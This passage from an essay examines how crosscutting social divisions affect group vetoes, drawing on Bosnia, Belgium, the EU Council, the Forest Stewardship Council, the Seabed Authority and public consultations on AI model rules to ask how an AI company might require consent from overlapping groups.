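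Joel Selway's later measure, from *Measurement of crosscutting cleavages and other multidimensional cleavage structures* (2011), separates the two by comparing the actual size of each intersection with the size it would have if the two memberships were unrelated. The measure is 1 when the memberships are unrelated, however many groups there are, and 0 when one predicts the other perfectly. In the running example, it falls from 1 to 0.8 when camp X is split 300 to 200, and to 0.4 when the split is 400 to 100. This makes it more useful to a company that wants to know whether a second partition would add anything to the first.

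Opinion camps seem to cut across ethnic groups a great deal. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017) compared people's ethnicity with their answers to survey questions about values in 76 countries. Ethnicity helped predict people's answers, but the answers varied far more within ethnic groups than between them. If the same is true of opinions about AI, vetoes for ethnic groups would protect the smaller side in a disagreement about values no better than national vetoes do.

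It may not be true of every opinion about AI. Whether a model should criticize a religion, for example, could divide people along religious lines much more sharply than a typical question about values. Before deciding which groups should have vetoes, a company could check by asking people about the principles it expects to change and calculating Selway's measure from their answers.

### Evidence from Mali and elsewhere

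These theories are hard to test because societies with crossing divisions differ from other societies in many other ways. Dunning and Harrison (2010), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting*, avoided this problem with an experiment in Mali, where parties do not form along ethnic lines and ethnicity is a poor guide to how people vote. They suspected that one reason was cousinage, a custom that treats people with certain surnames as "joking cousins". A Keita and a Coulibaly who have just met can exchange a standard set of jokes, even though the Keita belong to the Malinké ethnic group and the Coulibaly to the Bambara.

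Dunning (2008) describes the design in *Natural and Field Experiments*. The researchers filmed actors giving the same political speech and showed the film to people in the capital, Bamako. They randomly varied the politician's surname, from which viewers could tell both his ethnic group and whether he was their joking cousin. Four versions covered the combinations of ethnicity and cousinage, a fifth gave no surname, and a sixth gave the politician the viewer's own surname. Viewers then rated the speech and the politician, and said whether the speech made them want to vote for him.

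The working paper *Cross-cutting cleavages and ethnic voting* (Dunning and Harrison, 2009) reports that a politician's promises were more credible to viewers from his own ethnic group and to his joking cousins. Because these two ties cut across each other, neither became the main basis for choosing a candidate.

This is good evidence that a crossing tie can affect political judgments, since the surname each viewer heard was chosen at random. But the tie had this effect because people recognized it. In early trials, viewers could usually tell a politician's ethnicity from his surname, but they often misjudged whether he was a cousin, and the researchers had to revise their list of over 200 surnames. An opinion camp might be much harder to recognize. If a company sorts people into camps by their survey answers, those people may not know which camp they are in, let alone feel loyal to its members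 in other countries.

Robertson and Pop-Eleches (2011), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, are less optimistic. Drawing on survey experiments in Kyrgyzstan, they argue that cross-cutting divisions are not enough to produce cooperation between ethnic groups, and that much depends on exactly how the divisions cross.

Gubler and Selway (2012) studied data from over 100 countries and found that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to break out where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity. They argue that rebel leaders in such societies have trouble mobilizing people because potential fighters are less likely to identify with the nationalist cause, and because leaders find it harder to communicate with group members and keep them in line.

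That explanation is a poor fit for vetoes, because a veto needs only enough people to vote no, not people who will take large risks together as in a rebellion. The obstacles that stop a rebel leader may not stop 250 people who each dislike a proposal for their own reasons. The comparison between countries is also not an experiment, so something else about these societies could explain part of the difference.

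The effect can reverse in smaller conflicts. *Crosscutting cleavages and ethno-communal violence*, a study of fighting between Muslims and Christians in Indonesia after the fall of President Suharto, argues that crossing divisions should often make riots larger and more frequent. Mixed membership can give people more to compete over as well as more in common. If two religious groups have similar incomes, for example, the dominant one may see the other's wealth as a threat.

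*Crosscutting Cleavages, Political Institutions, and Democratic Resilience in the United States* presents data showing that party divisions among members of Congress increasingly align with differences of race, gender and religion. The political scientist Lilliana Mason argues in *Uncivil Agreement* (2018) that this sorting makes partisans more hostile to each other even when they don't disagree much more about policy. If she is right, aligned partitions could lead groups to refuse proposals for reasons that have little to do with their content. But many other things changed in American politics over the same decades, so the trend alone can't show how much of the hostility is due to sorting.

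None of these studies observed a group deciding whether to use a formal veto. They measured how people judged politicians, how often violence broke out, and who belonged to which party. Hostility probably makes refusals more likely, but people who get along well can also refuse a change they dislike.

### When crossing makes a faction worse off

Gordon and colleagues doubted that crossing divisions always help the losers, and built a mathematical model to test this. Three factions of equal size, A, B and C, disagree about two issues, so each faction's favorite policy is a point on a plane. The two factions closest to each other form a coalition and set the policy halfway between their points. The third faction's loss is the distance from its point to that policy.

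The simplest case supports the usual view. Suppose there are only two possible positions on each issue. A is at (0, 0), while B and C are both at (1, 1). B and C get exactly what they want, and the outcome is √2 (about 1.4) away from A. If C moves to (0, 1), it agrees with A on one issue and with B on the other. Rae and Taylor's measure, applied to pairs of factions, rises from 0 to 2/3. Whichever coalition forms, the excluded faction's loss falls to √1.25 (about 1.1).

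The result changes when factions can disagree by different amounts. In the next three cases, A stays at (0, 0) and B at (1, 1). They are the closest pair in each case, so the policy is always (1/2, 1/2).

| Position of C | Rae and Taylor's measure | C's distance from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 2) | 0 | √8.5 ≈ 2.9 |
| (−2, 1) | 1/3 | √6.5 ≈ 2.5 |
| (0, 4) | 1/3 | √12.5 ≈ 3.5 |

In the first case, no two factions agree on anything. In the second, C agrees with B on the vertical issue, and C's loss falls. In the third, C agrees with A on the horizontal issue, which also raises the measure to 1/3. But C has moved from 2 to 4 on the vertical issue, and its added loss there outweighs its gain from agreeing with A. The squared distance rises from 2.5² + 1.5² = 8.5 in the first case to 0.5² + 3.5² = 12.5 in the third.

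A loss of this kind can lead to a veto. Suppose the existing text is at about (−2.9, 4.9) and C can veto a move to (1/2, 1/2). The existing text is roughly 3 units from C in both the first and third cases. C would accept the move in the first case, where the new text would be slightly closer, at 2.9 units, but refuse it in the third, where the divisions cross more.

The factions in the third case disagree more than those in the first, with an average distance between them of about 2.9 compared with 2.5. So Gordon and colleagues also looked at what happens when that average stays constant. They used a different measure, which counts divisions as crossing if the closest pair of factions on one issue is not the closest pair on the other. When the average disagreement was low enough, a shift to crossing divisions always reduced the excluded faction's loss. When it was high, the loss could go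 either way. Crossing divisions are therefore less dependable when disagreement is high, which is also when vetoes are most likely.

### Should each issue have its own vote?

So far, one coalition has decided both issues. Gordon and colleagues also considered what happens when each issue has its own coalition. If the divisions on the two issues cut across each other, a faction that loses on one issue can help decide the other. Many people have recommended this kind of arrangement for divided societies.

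It often helps the most dissatisfied faction. Suppose the three factions disagree about where an AI model should be on the earlier 0-to-10 scale for moral advice and on a similar scale for caution about medical questions.

| | Moral advice | Medical caution |
|---|---|---|
| Faction A | 1 | 7 |
| Faction B | 7 | 1 |
| Faction C | 5 | 5 |

C is equally close to A and B. If A and C decide both issues together, they settle on (3, 6), which is √41, or about 6.4, away from B. If the factions decide the issues separately, B and C are closest on moral advice and settle on 6. A and C are closest on medical caution and also settle on 6. The resulting policy, (6, 6), is √26, or about 5.1, from both A and B, so no faction is as far from the policy as B was when A and C decided both issues together.

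Yet all three factions would prefer (5, 5), which is C's favorite and only √20, or about 4.5, from A and B. They don't reach it because the two factions that settle each issue ignore the third. B and C's agreement on moral advice moves the model away from A, and A and C's agreement on medical caution moves it away from B. Gordon and colleagues show that deciding issues separately can produce outcomes like this when divisions cross only partly, whereas a single coalition never passes up a change that everyone would welcome.

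Giving every faction a veto would solve this problem only if the factions could vote on both issues at once. Starting from (6, 6), all three would consent to a package that moved the policy to (5, 5). But if the two changes came up separately, B would refuse the change to moral advice and A would refuse the change to medical caution. A company that puts every amendment to a separate vote could therefore have changes vetoed that every faction would accept as a package.

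Separate decisions can also hurt the most dissatisfied faction. In an example from Gordon and colleagues, faction A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 1) and C at (0.48, 3). When one coalition decides everything, A and B choose (0.5, 0.5), which is almost exactly what C wants on the horizontal issue. When the issues are decided separately, C joins A, the closest faction on the horizontal issue, and they settle on 0.24. C now has a share in the decision but gets a slightly worse result, since its distance from the policy rises from about 2.50 to 2.51. Such harm occurs when the same faction is the most dissatisfied under both arrangements, and is moderate enough on one issue and extreme enough on the other. In all other cases with crossing divisions, separate decisions leave the most dissatisfied faction better off than a single coalition does.

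### Do the divisions have to matter equally?

Political scientists have disagreed about how important the second division has to be. Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1972 that the second division must matter politically. If a society treats religion as a private matter, for instance, having several religions within each ethnic group makes no difference to an ethnic conflict. Dahl had come close to the opposite view in 1966, when he wrote that crossing divisions encourage conciliation "only if some cleavages are less significant than others".

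The earlier arithmetic supports Rabushka and Shepsle's main point. Suppose a proposal has 65 percent support, and the pulls of nation and camp add up to 20 points. If each is worth 10, every group in the crossing society consents. If the camps account for all 20, camp Y's support is 45 percent, and it refuses however evenly its members are spread between the nations. If the camps account for 15 and the nations for 5, camp Y's support is 50 percent, and it still refuses. Sharing a nation with the other camp helps prevent a veto only if nationality affects how people vote.

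Dahl's condition is harder to defend as he stated it, because two equal pulls of 10 points cause no refusals. But two equal pulls of 15 points lead both a nation and a camp to refuse, and he may have had conflicts that intense in mind. In the example, refusal depends on whether the stronger pull is large enough to use up a group's margin of support, much more than on whether the pulls are equal.

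Gordon and colleagues' model supports neither side completely, although they hoped it would settle the dispute. When one coalition decides every issue, a change in the issues' relative importance can make the most dissatisfied faction better or worse off. When the factions decide each issue separately, relative importance doesn't affect which coalitions form, and a faction may have a say only on the issue that hardly matters to it.

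The importance of a division can also change, as two of their historical examples show. In Britain after 1688, landowners and financiers disagreed over taxes, but landowners were themselves divided about religious toleration. Tolerant landowners therefore had something in common with the financiers, many of whom had lent money to the government. According to the political scientist David Stasavage, a series of compromises between these groups held the Whig coalition in Parliament together and preserved the land tax that paid the interest on the public debt. Britain could then borrow cheaply to fight its wars.

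In the United States, the main dispute between the parties after 1828 was over economic questions such as tariffs and a national bank. The Whig party had members on both sides of the slavery question, and southern Whigs joined the Democrats to impose gag rules that stopped the House of Representatives from considering antislavery petitions. Some of the calm in this period thus came from keeping the most divisive question off the agenda, to the detriment of enslaved people. By 1854, slavery had replaced economics as the main division. The Whig party collapsed, and the Civil War began in 1861.

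Americans still disagreed about tariffs and banks, but those disagreements no longer did much to unite people on opposite sides of the slavery question. A company that chose two ways of grouping people because they cut across each other could have the same problem if a new dispute made one membership matter far more than the other.

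## What happened where two divisions had to consent?

Bosnia and Herzegovina lets both territories and ethnic groups block national laws, so it is one of the closest things in government to a multi-partition rule. Its constitution is part of the Dayton Agreement, which ended the country's war in 1995. The territories are two "entities", the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and the Republika Srpska, which jointly own a small third area, the Brčko District. The ethnic groups are the Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs, known in the constitution as "constituent peoples". Everyone else is classed as "Others", including Roma and Jewish citizens and people of mixed parentage who do not identify with any one people.

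### How the two divisions came to align

Census figures in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) show how much the peoples and the entities overlap. The 1991 figures cover the areas that later became the entities.

| | Federation, 1991 | Federation, 2013 | Republika Srpska, 1991 | Republika Srpska, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosniacs | 52.3% | 70.4% | 28% | 14% |
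| Croats | 21.9% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 2.4% |
| Serbs | 17.6% | 2.5% | 55.5% | 81.5% |
| Others | 8.2% | 4.6% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

In 1991, about 65 percent of Serbs lived in what became the Republika Srpska. By 2013, more than 90 percent did. On these figures, Selway's measure of crosscutting, where 1 means the two memberships are unrelated, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2. Much of the change came from the war, when armed forces drove people out of areas another group wanted to control.

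The ethnic and territorial divisions still cross in the Federation, which Bosniacs and Croats share, although the boundary separates most Serbs from both. Bosniacs outnumber Croats there by three to one, so a veto for the Federation does little to protect Croats from Bosniacs.

### Two vetoes for the same delegates

Every national law has to pass two houses. The House of Representatives has 42 members, 28 elected in the Federation and 14 in the Republika Srpska. The House of Peoples has five Bosniacs and five Croats from the Federation and five Serbs from the Republika Srpska.

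The territorial veto, called entity voting, applies to every decision in both houses. The majority for a proposal must include one-third of the members from each entity. If it doesn't, the chair of the house and two deputies, one from each people, have three days to reach an agreement. If they fail, the house votes again, and a majority is enough to pass the proposal unless at least two-thirds of either entity's members vote no.

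| | Members | Yes votes needed in the first vote | No votes that block in the second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives, Federation | 28 | 10 | 19 |
| House of Representatives, Republika Srpska | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| House of Peoples, Federation | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| House of Peoples, Republika Srpska | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The ethnic veto is available only in the House of Peoples. Three of a people's five delegates can declare that a proposal is "destructive of a vital interest" of their people. The proposal then needs separate majorities of the Bosniac, Croat and Serb delegates who vote. If most of another people's delegates dispute the claim, a commission with one delegate from each people tries to settle the matter. If it fails to do so within five days, the case goes to the Constitutional Court.

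For Serbs, the vital-interest veto looks like a better version of the entity veto. The five Serb delegates are the whole delegation of the Republika Srpska, and blocking a law takes four of them through entity voting but only three through a vital-interest claim. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, made a similar point in its *Opinion on the Constitutional Situation in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2005). It thought the entity veto seemed redundant because that veto was likely to matter only for the Republika Srpska, which the vital-interest veto already protected.

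In practice, entity voting, the supposedly redundant veto, did most of the blocking. Begić's *The Dayton Concept of Performing Legislative and Other Functions* reports that Serb delegates have never used the vital-interest veto at the national level, while members from the Republika Srpska regularly use entity voting. It cites a count of 136 laws that failed between 1997 and 2007 because the Republika Srpska did not consent, and 20 because the Federation did not. Another 55 failed through entity voting between December 2018 and mid-2021.

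Begić is a law professor and member of parliament who has challenged entity voting in court, so he is not a neutral observer. But Bahtić-Kunrath (2011), in *Of veto players and entity-voting*, reached a similar conclusion from the laws that parliament adopted and rejected between 2006 and 2010. She found that entity voting was an important reason so little changed, and that delegates from both entities had taken its use to extremes.

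Begić argues that delegates who could use either veto chose entity voting because it is part of the ordinary voting procedure, so nobody has to give a reason and no court reviews the result. A vital-interest claim has to name a harm and can end up in court.

The procedure blocked two laws that Bosnia needed to buy COVID-19 vaccines quickly. In February 2021, the House of Representatives passed them by 30 votes to none. In the House of Peoples, nine delegates voted yes, all of them from the Federation. Four delegates from the Republika Srpska voted no and one abstained, so the laws lacked the two votes they needed from that entity. The second vote, in April, had the same result, and the laws failed because the four votes against were more than two-thirds of the Republika Srpska delegation.

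Counts of failed laws leave out proposals that were never made because their supporters expected a veto. The Venice Commission considered this preventive effect a bigger problem than the vetoes themselves, since a delegation that refuses to compromise can get its way before a vote. A people's delegates can also stop the House of Peoples from meeting by staying away. A quorum requires at least three delegates from each people, so three absences from the same people are enough to prevent one.

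### Making a group justify its veto

The constitution does not define a vital interest, and it limits the Constitutional Court to checking that the procedure was correct. But in a 2004 dispute over a higher education law, the court examined the reasons behind a claim of vital interest, accepting one argument and rejecting another.

In one ruling, the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina rejected a people's veto claim and sent the proposal back to parliament under the ordinary procedure, which includes entity voting. So even after the court overrules a people's veto for lack of a good reason, an entity can still block the same law without giving any reason.

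Levy and O'Flynn (2024), in *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring*, argue that group vetoes encourage parties to present more and more issues as vital, even mundane ones. They propose a permanent, independent umpire to decide whether a veto is consistent with the interests of everyone it affects. The umpire would apply the proportionality tests that courts already use in disputes over rights. They accept that creating an umpire gives little reason, by itself, to expect the losing side to respect its decisions. Northern Ireland's parties agreed to a weaker safeguard in 2020, requiring a statement of reasons and a 14-day period of consideration for a veto petition.

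Another option is to limit the veto to certain subjects. The Venice Commission recommended a strict definition of vital interests, focused on areas such as language, education and culture. Kosovo's constitution lists the laws that need a separate majority among minority members. But Szabó (2022), in *Ethnic conciliation in parliaments*, points out that the list includes all legislation on education and local government, so minority members can block laws that have no particular effect on minorities.

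A company could combine the two ideas by, for example, letting a religious community veto changes to how an AI model discusses that community's faith, as long as the community explained the harm it expected. The company would also need someone independent to decide whether a broader change, such as a new rule on satire, fell within the veto. If the company made that decision itself, it could overrule a group by defining the group's interests narrowly.

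### People with the wrong combination

Bosnia's two partitions also determine who can hold office. Its three-member presidency consists of a Bosniac and a Croat from the Federation and a Serb from the Republika Srpska. The House of Peoples uses the same three combinations. Serbs in the Federation, Bosniacs and Croats in the Republika Srpska, and Others anywhere cannot stand for either body.

On the 2013 figures, about 385,000 people, or 11 percent of the population, were in one of those positions. On the 1991 figures, the share would have been about a third. The closer alignment means the rule excludes fewer people, but those it excludes are now small, scattered minorities.

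They can still vote, but only for certain seats. A Serb in the Federation cannot vote for the Serb member of the presidency, and a Bosniac in the Republika Srpska can vote only for the Serb member. Voters in the Federation can vote for either the Bosniac or the Croat member. Bosniacs far outnumber Croats there, so they could decide who fills both seats.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the exclusion in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009). Dervo Sejdić is Roma and Jakob Finci is Jewish, so neither could stand for the House of Peoples or the presidency. The court held that this was discrimination, with no objective and reasonable justification. It reached the same conclusion in later cases, including *Pilav* (2016), brought by a Bosniac from the Republika Srpska. Bosnia has still not changed the relevant parts of its constitution.

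Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser living in the Sarajevo area, complained instead as a voter, because the combined ethnic and territorial rules prevented him from voting for the candidates he preferred. In August 2023, a chamber of judges ruled by six votes to one that the rules for the House of Peoples and the presidency were discriminatory.

The government then took the case to the court's Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which declared it inadmissible on June 25, 2025. One ground was that Kovačević had abused the right to apply to the court. He had made offensive accusations against its then president, and the judges thought he had given deceptive information about his ethnicity. A city council website had listed him as a Croat until he had the entry removed during the case. Verfassungsblog (2025) reports that the vote on this ground was 16 to 1.

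The other ground matters more for voting rules. The Grand Chamber held that Kovačević was not a victim, because he had not shown a direct enough link between the rules and any harm to him as a voter. In its view, he was asking for a general change to Bosnia's constitution. As a result, the 2023 ruling in his favor no longer stood. But the decision did not overturn *Sejdić and Finci*, which concerned the right to run for office, or establish that the rules treat voters fairly.

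On February 3, 2026, the European Court of Human Rights applied the same distinction in two cases brought by Begić. In *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), it rejected his complaint that entity voting lets a minority block laws, saying that the right to free elections does not guarantee every voter equal influence. He won the other case, *Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026). Although he was a member of the House of Representatives, he could not stand for chair or deputy chair because he does not identify with any constituent people. Those posts carry power because the three people who hold them can, if they all agree, pass a law that lacks one-third support from an entity.

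So the court has repeatedly condemned rules that exclude people from office because they belong to the wrong group, but it has not condemned the vetoes. A person outside the recognized groups may win the right to stand for office and still belong to no group whose consent the law requires.

### Belgium

Belgium's groups are also closely tied to territory, but its strongest veto covers fewer subjects. Each member of the lower house belongs to a Dutch or French language group, and outside Brussels the group depends on where the member was elected. Under Article 4 of the constitution, certain laws, including many on the structure of the state, need a special majority. In each house, a majority of each language group must be present, and the law needs a majority of the votes in each group and two-thirds of all votes cast.

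The overall requirement adds a constraint here because its threshold is higher than the one for the groups. Suppose the lower house has 90 Dutch-speaking and 60 French-speaking members and everybody votes. Bare majorities in the two groups would provide 46 + 31 = 77 votes, short of the 100 needed for two-thirds of the house. All the Dutch speakers and ten French speakers could reach 100, but the proposal would still fail because it lacked a majority among the French speakers.

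For ordinary bills, a language group can use the alarm-bell procedure. Under Article 54, three-quarters of the group's members (not two-thirds, as Szabó says) must sign a motion explaining why a bill could seriously damage relations between the communities. Parliament then suspends the bill, and the federal government has 30 days to give its opinion and suggest changes. After that, parliament can pass the bill by the usual majority. A group can use the procedure only once per bill, and not for budgets or laws that need a special majority.

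Szabó counts only two uses of the alarm bell since the procedure began in 1970. That small number is a poor measure of how much conflict there was. The second use was in a dispute over electoral district boundaries. The government fell, and early elections followed. After the 2010 election, Belgium took 541 days to form a government. The negotiations eventually led to a reform of the state between 2012 and 2014, so the special majority did not stop Belgium from changing its basic rules.

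The delay also strengthens a language group that is about to lose in parliament, because the group can use it to move the dispute to the cabinet, where its ministers can refuse to agree. The Belgian cabinet has equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, apart from the prime minister, and decides by consensus. An AI company could easily copy the 30-day delay, but it would have a much weaker effect if only the company's own executives considered the objection.

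German speakers have their own community and parliament but no language group in the federal parliament, so a special-majority law can pass without their separate consent. Members elected in their area join the French group in the lower house, and the senator who represents their community belongs to neither group.

### The Council of the European Union

The EU's Council applies two tests, but both divide people only by country. They count the votes of the same national ministers, first with one vote each and then weighted by each country's population. Under the Lisbon Treaty, a proposal from the European Commission needs the support of 55 percent of the member states (now 15 of 27), representing 65 percent of the EU's population. For most other proposals, the first threshold rises to 72 percent, or 20 states.

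The two tests can still give different results. The 15 smallest states could pass the first but fall far short of the second, because they have only about 14 percent of the EU's population. But the population test doesn't give any new kind of group a say. If a minister votes yes, it counts everyone in that country as a supporter, including those who voted for the opposition. A language community or an opinion camp spread across several countries could lose in all of them, as the minority-language speakers did in the example with two nations.

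The Council usually looks for broad agreement before it votes, so formal defeats are rare and do not show how often the rule has blocked a proposal. The EU has a stricter rule for changing its treaties, which requires every member state to agree to the change and ratify it.

### The Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council certifies timber and paper from responsibly managed forests. Its members include companies, environmental groups, labor unions and Indigenous organizations. At its General Assembly, each member votes in an economic, social or environmental chamber. Each chamber is divided into North, for members from high-income countries, and South, for all other members.

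A motion needs a majority in each of the three chambers, so any chamber can veto it. It doesn't need a majority in the North or the South, but each holds half of the voting weight in every chamber, however many members it has. If a chamber had 300 northern and 100 southern members, each southern vote would weigh three times as much as a northern one, leaving aside a separate adjustment that gives individuals less weight than organizations.

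The weighting makes the two partitions cross perfectly, as in the crossing society. It also leaves the South in the same position as camp Y when only the nations had vetoes. Suppose every northern member and one-tenth of the southern vote support a motion. Each chamber then has 55 percent in favor, and the motion passes although nine-tenths of the South opposes it. If the North is united, the South can block the motion only if it is united too. If 20 percent of the North opposes the motion, the South can block it with 80 percent of its own vote.

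So the South has more influence than its membership alone would give it, but it does not have a veto. Neither do Indigenous organizations, which share the social chamber with other groups. Each member belongs to only one chamber, so an organization that represents a forest community and also sells timber cannot vote in both the social and economic chambers. Many people who live in or near certified forests are not members.

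### The International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its Council has 36 member states, and a 1994 agreement on the law of the sea divides most of them into four chambers for voting. Three chambers have four members each. They represent major consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed, major investors in seabed mining, and major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land. The fourth chamber consists of the developing countries elected to the other 24 seats. Six of those seats are for developing countries with special interests, and 18 are for geographical balance.

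These interests overlap, because a large economy can be both an importer and an investor. The agreement deals with this before the vote by allowing a state that qualifies for several groups to be a candidate for only one, and to represent only that group in the Council. Developed countries elected for geographical balance belong to no chamber, so they vote as other members do but have no group veto.

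When the Council cannot reach consensus, most decisions of substance need two-thirds of the votes and fail if a majority in any chamber opposes them. In a chamber of four, three votes against are needed to block a proposal. A two-two split does not block it, but would under a concurrence rule that requires more than half of each group.

The chambers make ordinary decisions harder to pass, but they make plans to explore or mine the seabed easier to approve. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, it goes ahead unless the Council rejects it by two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in every chamber. If all 36 members vote, two states in a four-member chamber can save a plan that the other 34 want to reject.

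An AI company would face the same choice. Even with the same number of groups holding a veto, a principle they disagree about survives if every group must consent to changing it, but lapses if every group must consent to keeping it.

Few refusals by the chambers are on record, because the Council mostly works by consensus. Its best-known delay, over regulations for commercial mining, comes from the requirement for consensus rather than from the chambers. A single member of the Council can hold up the regulations, and the members had still not agreed on them in July 2025 after years of negotiations.

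### The number of divisions or their alignment?

There is no sign among the five bodies that deadlock grows with the number of divisions. The Forest Stewardship Council divides its members in two ways and the Seabed Authority has four chambers, but the clearest record of blocked decisions comes from Bosnia, where the second division hardly changes who can refuse consent.

The alignment of ethnic group with territory fits the Bosnian record better. Members from the Republika Srpska, who are mostly Serbs, did most of the blocking, and few of them had ties that would discourage it. But Belgium's language groups are also closely aligned with territory, and they agreed on several major reforms of the state. Bosnia's entity veto covers every decision and needs no justification, while Belgium's full veto covers only certain laws and its alarm bell only delays the rest. This difference in veto powers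 could matter more than how either country divides its people.

Szabó concludes more broadly that formal vetoes make ethnic conflicts worse and that informal arrangements based on trust work better. But the conflicts could just as well have led to the vetoes, since the parties to a war are more likely to demand vetoes than people who already trust each other. They would probably also find it hard to agree under any rule. In addition, Bosnia has an international official, the High Representative, who can impose binding decisions when local politicians fail to agree. This may have kept the country running, but it may also have made the consequences of refusing to agree less serious.

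These five cases are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Only two are countries, and one has no second partition. The members of the other two are organizations and governments with particular interests in forests or seabed minerals, not whole populations. None of the five changed its partitions while everything else stayed the same, and most have no good count of what the rules stopped.

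The comparison within Bosnia is more informative because the same Serb delegates had both vetoes and used only the one that required no reasons. But it covers only one parliament, made up of professional politicians. Members of the public voting on an AI's principles might have less to gain from obstruction, or be less willing to write down their reasons.

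## How do AI consultations and rating systems handle several divisions?

Researchers and AI companies have asked the public how AI models should behave, and a few have divided people into groups in several ways and measured support in each group. These exercises are the nearest thing in AI to a rule requiring consent from several overlapping kinds of group. But they only measure agreement, whereas a chamber of the Forest Stewardship Council or an entity in Bosnia can block a proposal.

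### Who can change the rules today

No AI developer is known to let separate groups of the public refuse a change to its model's rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the revision of October 29, 2026, says that models need to understand human values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI still decides which values go into the text. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, while developers and users direct the model within those limits.

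OpenAI kept considerable discretion over how it used its 2025 survey. English-reading participants in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the two rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Where they differed, researchers and AI models drafted changes to the Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

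The survey also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research, although disagreements are the main reason to require consent from groups. OpenAI added that public input was less likely to change principles with higher authority in the Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

Askell and colleagues list company staff and several Claude models as contributors to Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic also consulted more than a dozen external reviewers, alongside a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly accepts that its text is not a constitution "flowing from the governed". The reviewers gave advice as individuals, and none held a veto on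 behalf of a nation or a faith.

People who dislike one company's rules for its AI can switch to another company's model. For example, Microsoft's code of conduct, published on September 14, 2026, rejects legal personhood for AI, while Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status. But switching gives people no say over the rules of the model they stopped using, which still govern the answers it gives everyone still using it.

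### Three policies and 19 segments

The closest precedent for counting support under several ways of dividing people into groups is *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023). As part of an OpenAI program on democratic input, they developed three sets of guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines. Each set took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved at least 1,500 Americans.

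They began each time with a panel of 250 to 300 people, who learned about the issue, answered open questions in their own words and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on hundreds of answers, so software predicted the missing votes from the ones people had cast. The researchers then gave each answer a bridging score, which ranks a statement by its support across groups that usually disagree. Theirs was the lowest agreement in any demographic group:

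bᵢ = min(aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂, …, aᵢₙ),

where aᵢⱼ is the share of group j that agrees with answer i.

Two answers about how an AI should handle vaccine debates each had 55 percent agreement overall. The first was that the AI should give people all the available information and refer them to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The second was that it should explain the arguments on each side. Only 46 percent of the youngest age group agreed with the first, while at least 51 percent of every age, gender and religious group shown agreed with the second. The bridging score therefore puts the second ahead, although a ranking by overall support would treat the two as equal.

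GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring answers into 30 to 40 draft clauses, and the researchers picked 7 to 15 of them. Experts suggested improvements, a second panel of 250 to 300 people gave feedback, and the researchers revised the text again. Finally, a new panel of about 1,000 people read the guidelines and arguments for and against them, then said whether they supported the guidelines.

The researchers divided each final panel separately by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. This gave 19 segments of at least 100 people each. The segments have up to 810 intersections, which the researchers did not score. The next table gives the lowest support in each division and the segment where it occurred.

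| Partition | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 72% (18–24 and 25–34) | 78% (35–44) | 73% (35–44) |
| Gender | 70% (women) | 79% (women) | 75% (women) |
| Religion | 70% (non-religious) | 75% (non-Christian religious) | 76% (Christian) |
| Race | 70% (Black) | 79% (other) | 74% (other) |
| Education | 70% (high school or less) | 79% (high school or less) | 76% (high school or less) |
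| Political party | 72% (independents) | 77% (Republicans) | 72% (Republicans) |
| Lowest in all six | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| Overall support | 75% | 81% | 78% |

If the researchers had divided people only by party, the lowest scores would have been 72, 77 and 72 percent. Dividing them in five more ways lowered the minimum by two points on medical advice and two on wars and conflicts, and did not change it on vaccines. All three policies would easily have passed a rule requiring support from more than half of every segment.

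Suppose the threshold were stricter, and each segment had to reach 71 percent. The medical policy would pass with party as the only partition, and it would still pass if age were added. Adding any one of gender, religion, race or education would block it.

The four segments tied at 70 percent also overlap. Any non-religious Black woman with a high school education who did not support the policy lowered all four figures. Someone who saw only the list of segments that fell short could easily overestimate how many people were unhappy.

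### Proposals written to pass

The small drop from adding partitions is encouraging, but it applies to proposals that the researchers had designed to win support everywhere. They built the first drafts from answers with high bridging scores, then revised them to meet objections. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not directly handle questions where there is no consensus but somebody still has to decide. A company that wanted to change how its model discusses abortion might find that adding a second or third partition causes a drop of much more than two points.

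The study gives some support to Calhoun's hope that people who need everyone's agreement will look for compromises. The researchers looked for compromises without a formal veto because they had chosen to measure success by the lowest-scoring group. It helped that they had no stake in a particular policy. A company with a commercial reason to want a change might be less willing to revise it.

Their process also left important choices to the team, such as which draft clauses to keep and which objections to answer. The researchers list this dependence on facilitators as a limitation. A group that can refuse a finished text still has little influence if other people decide what the text contains.

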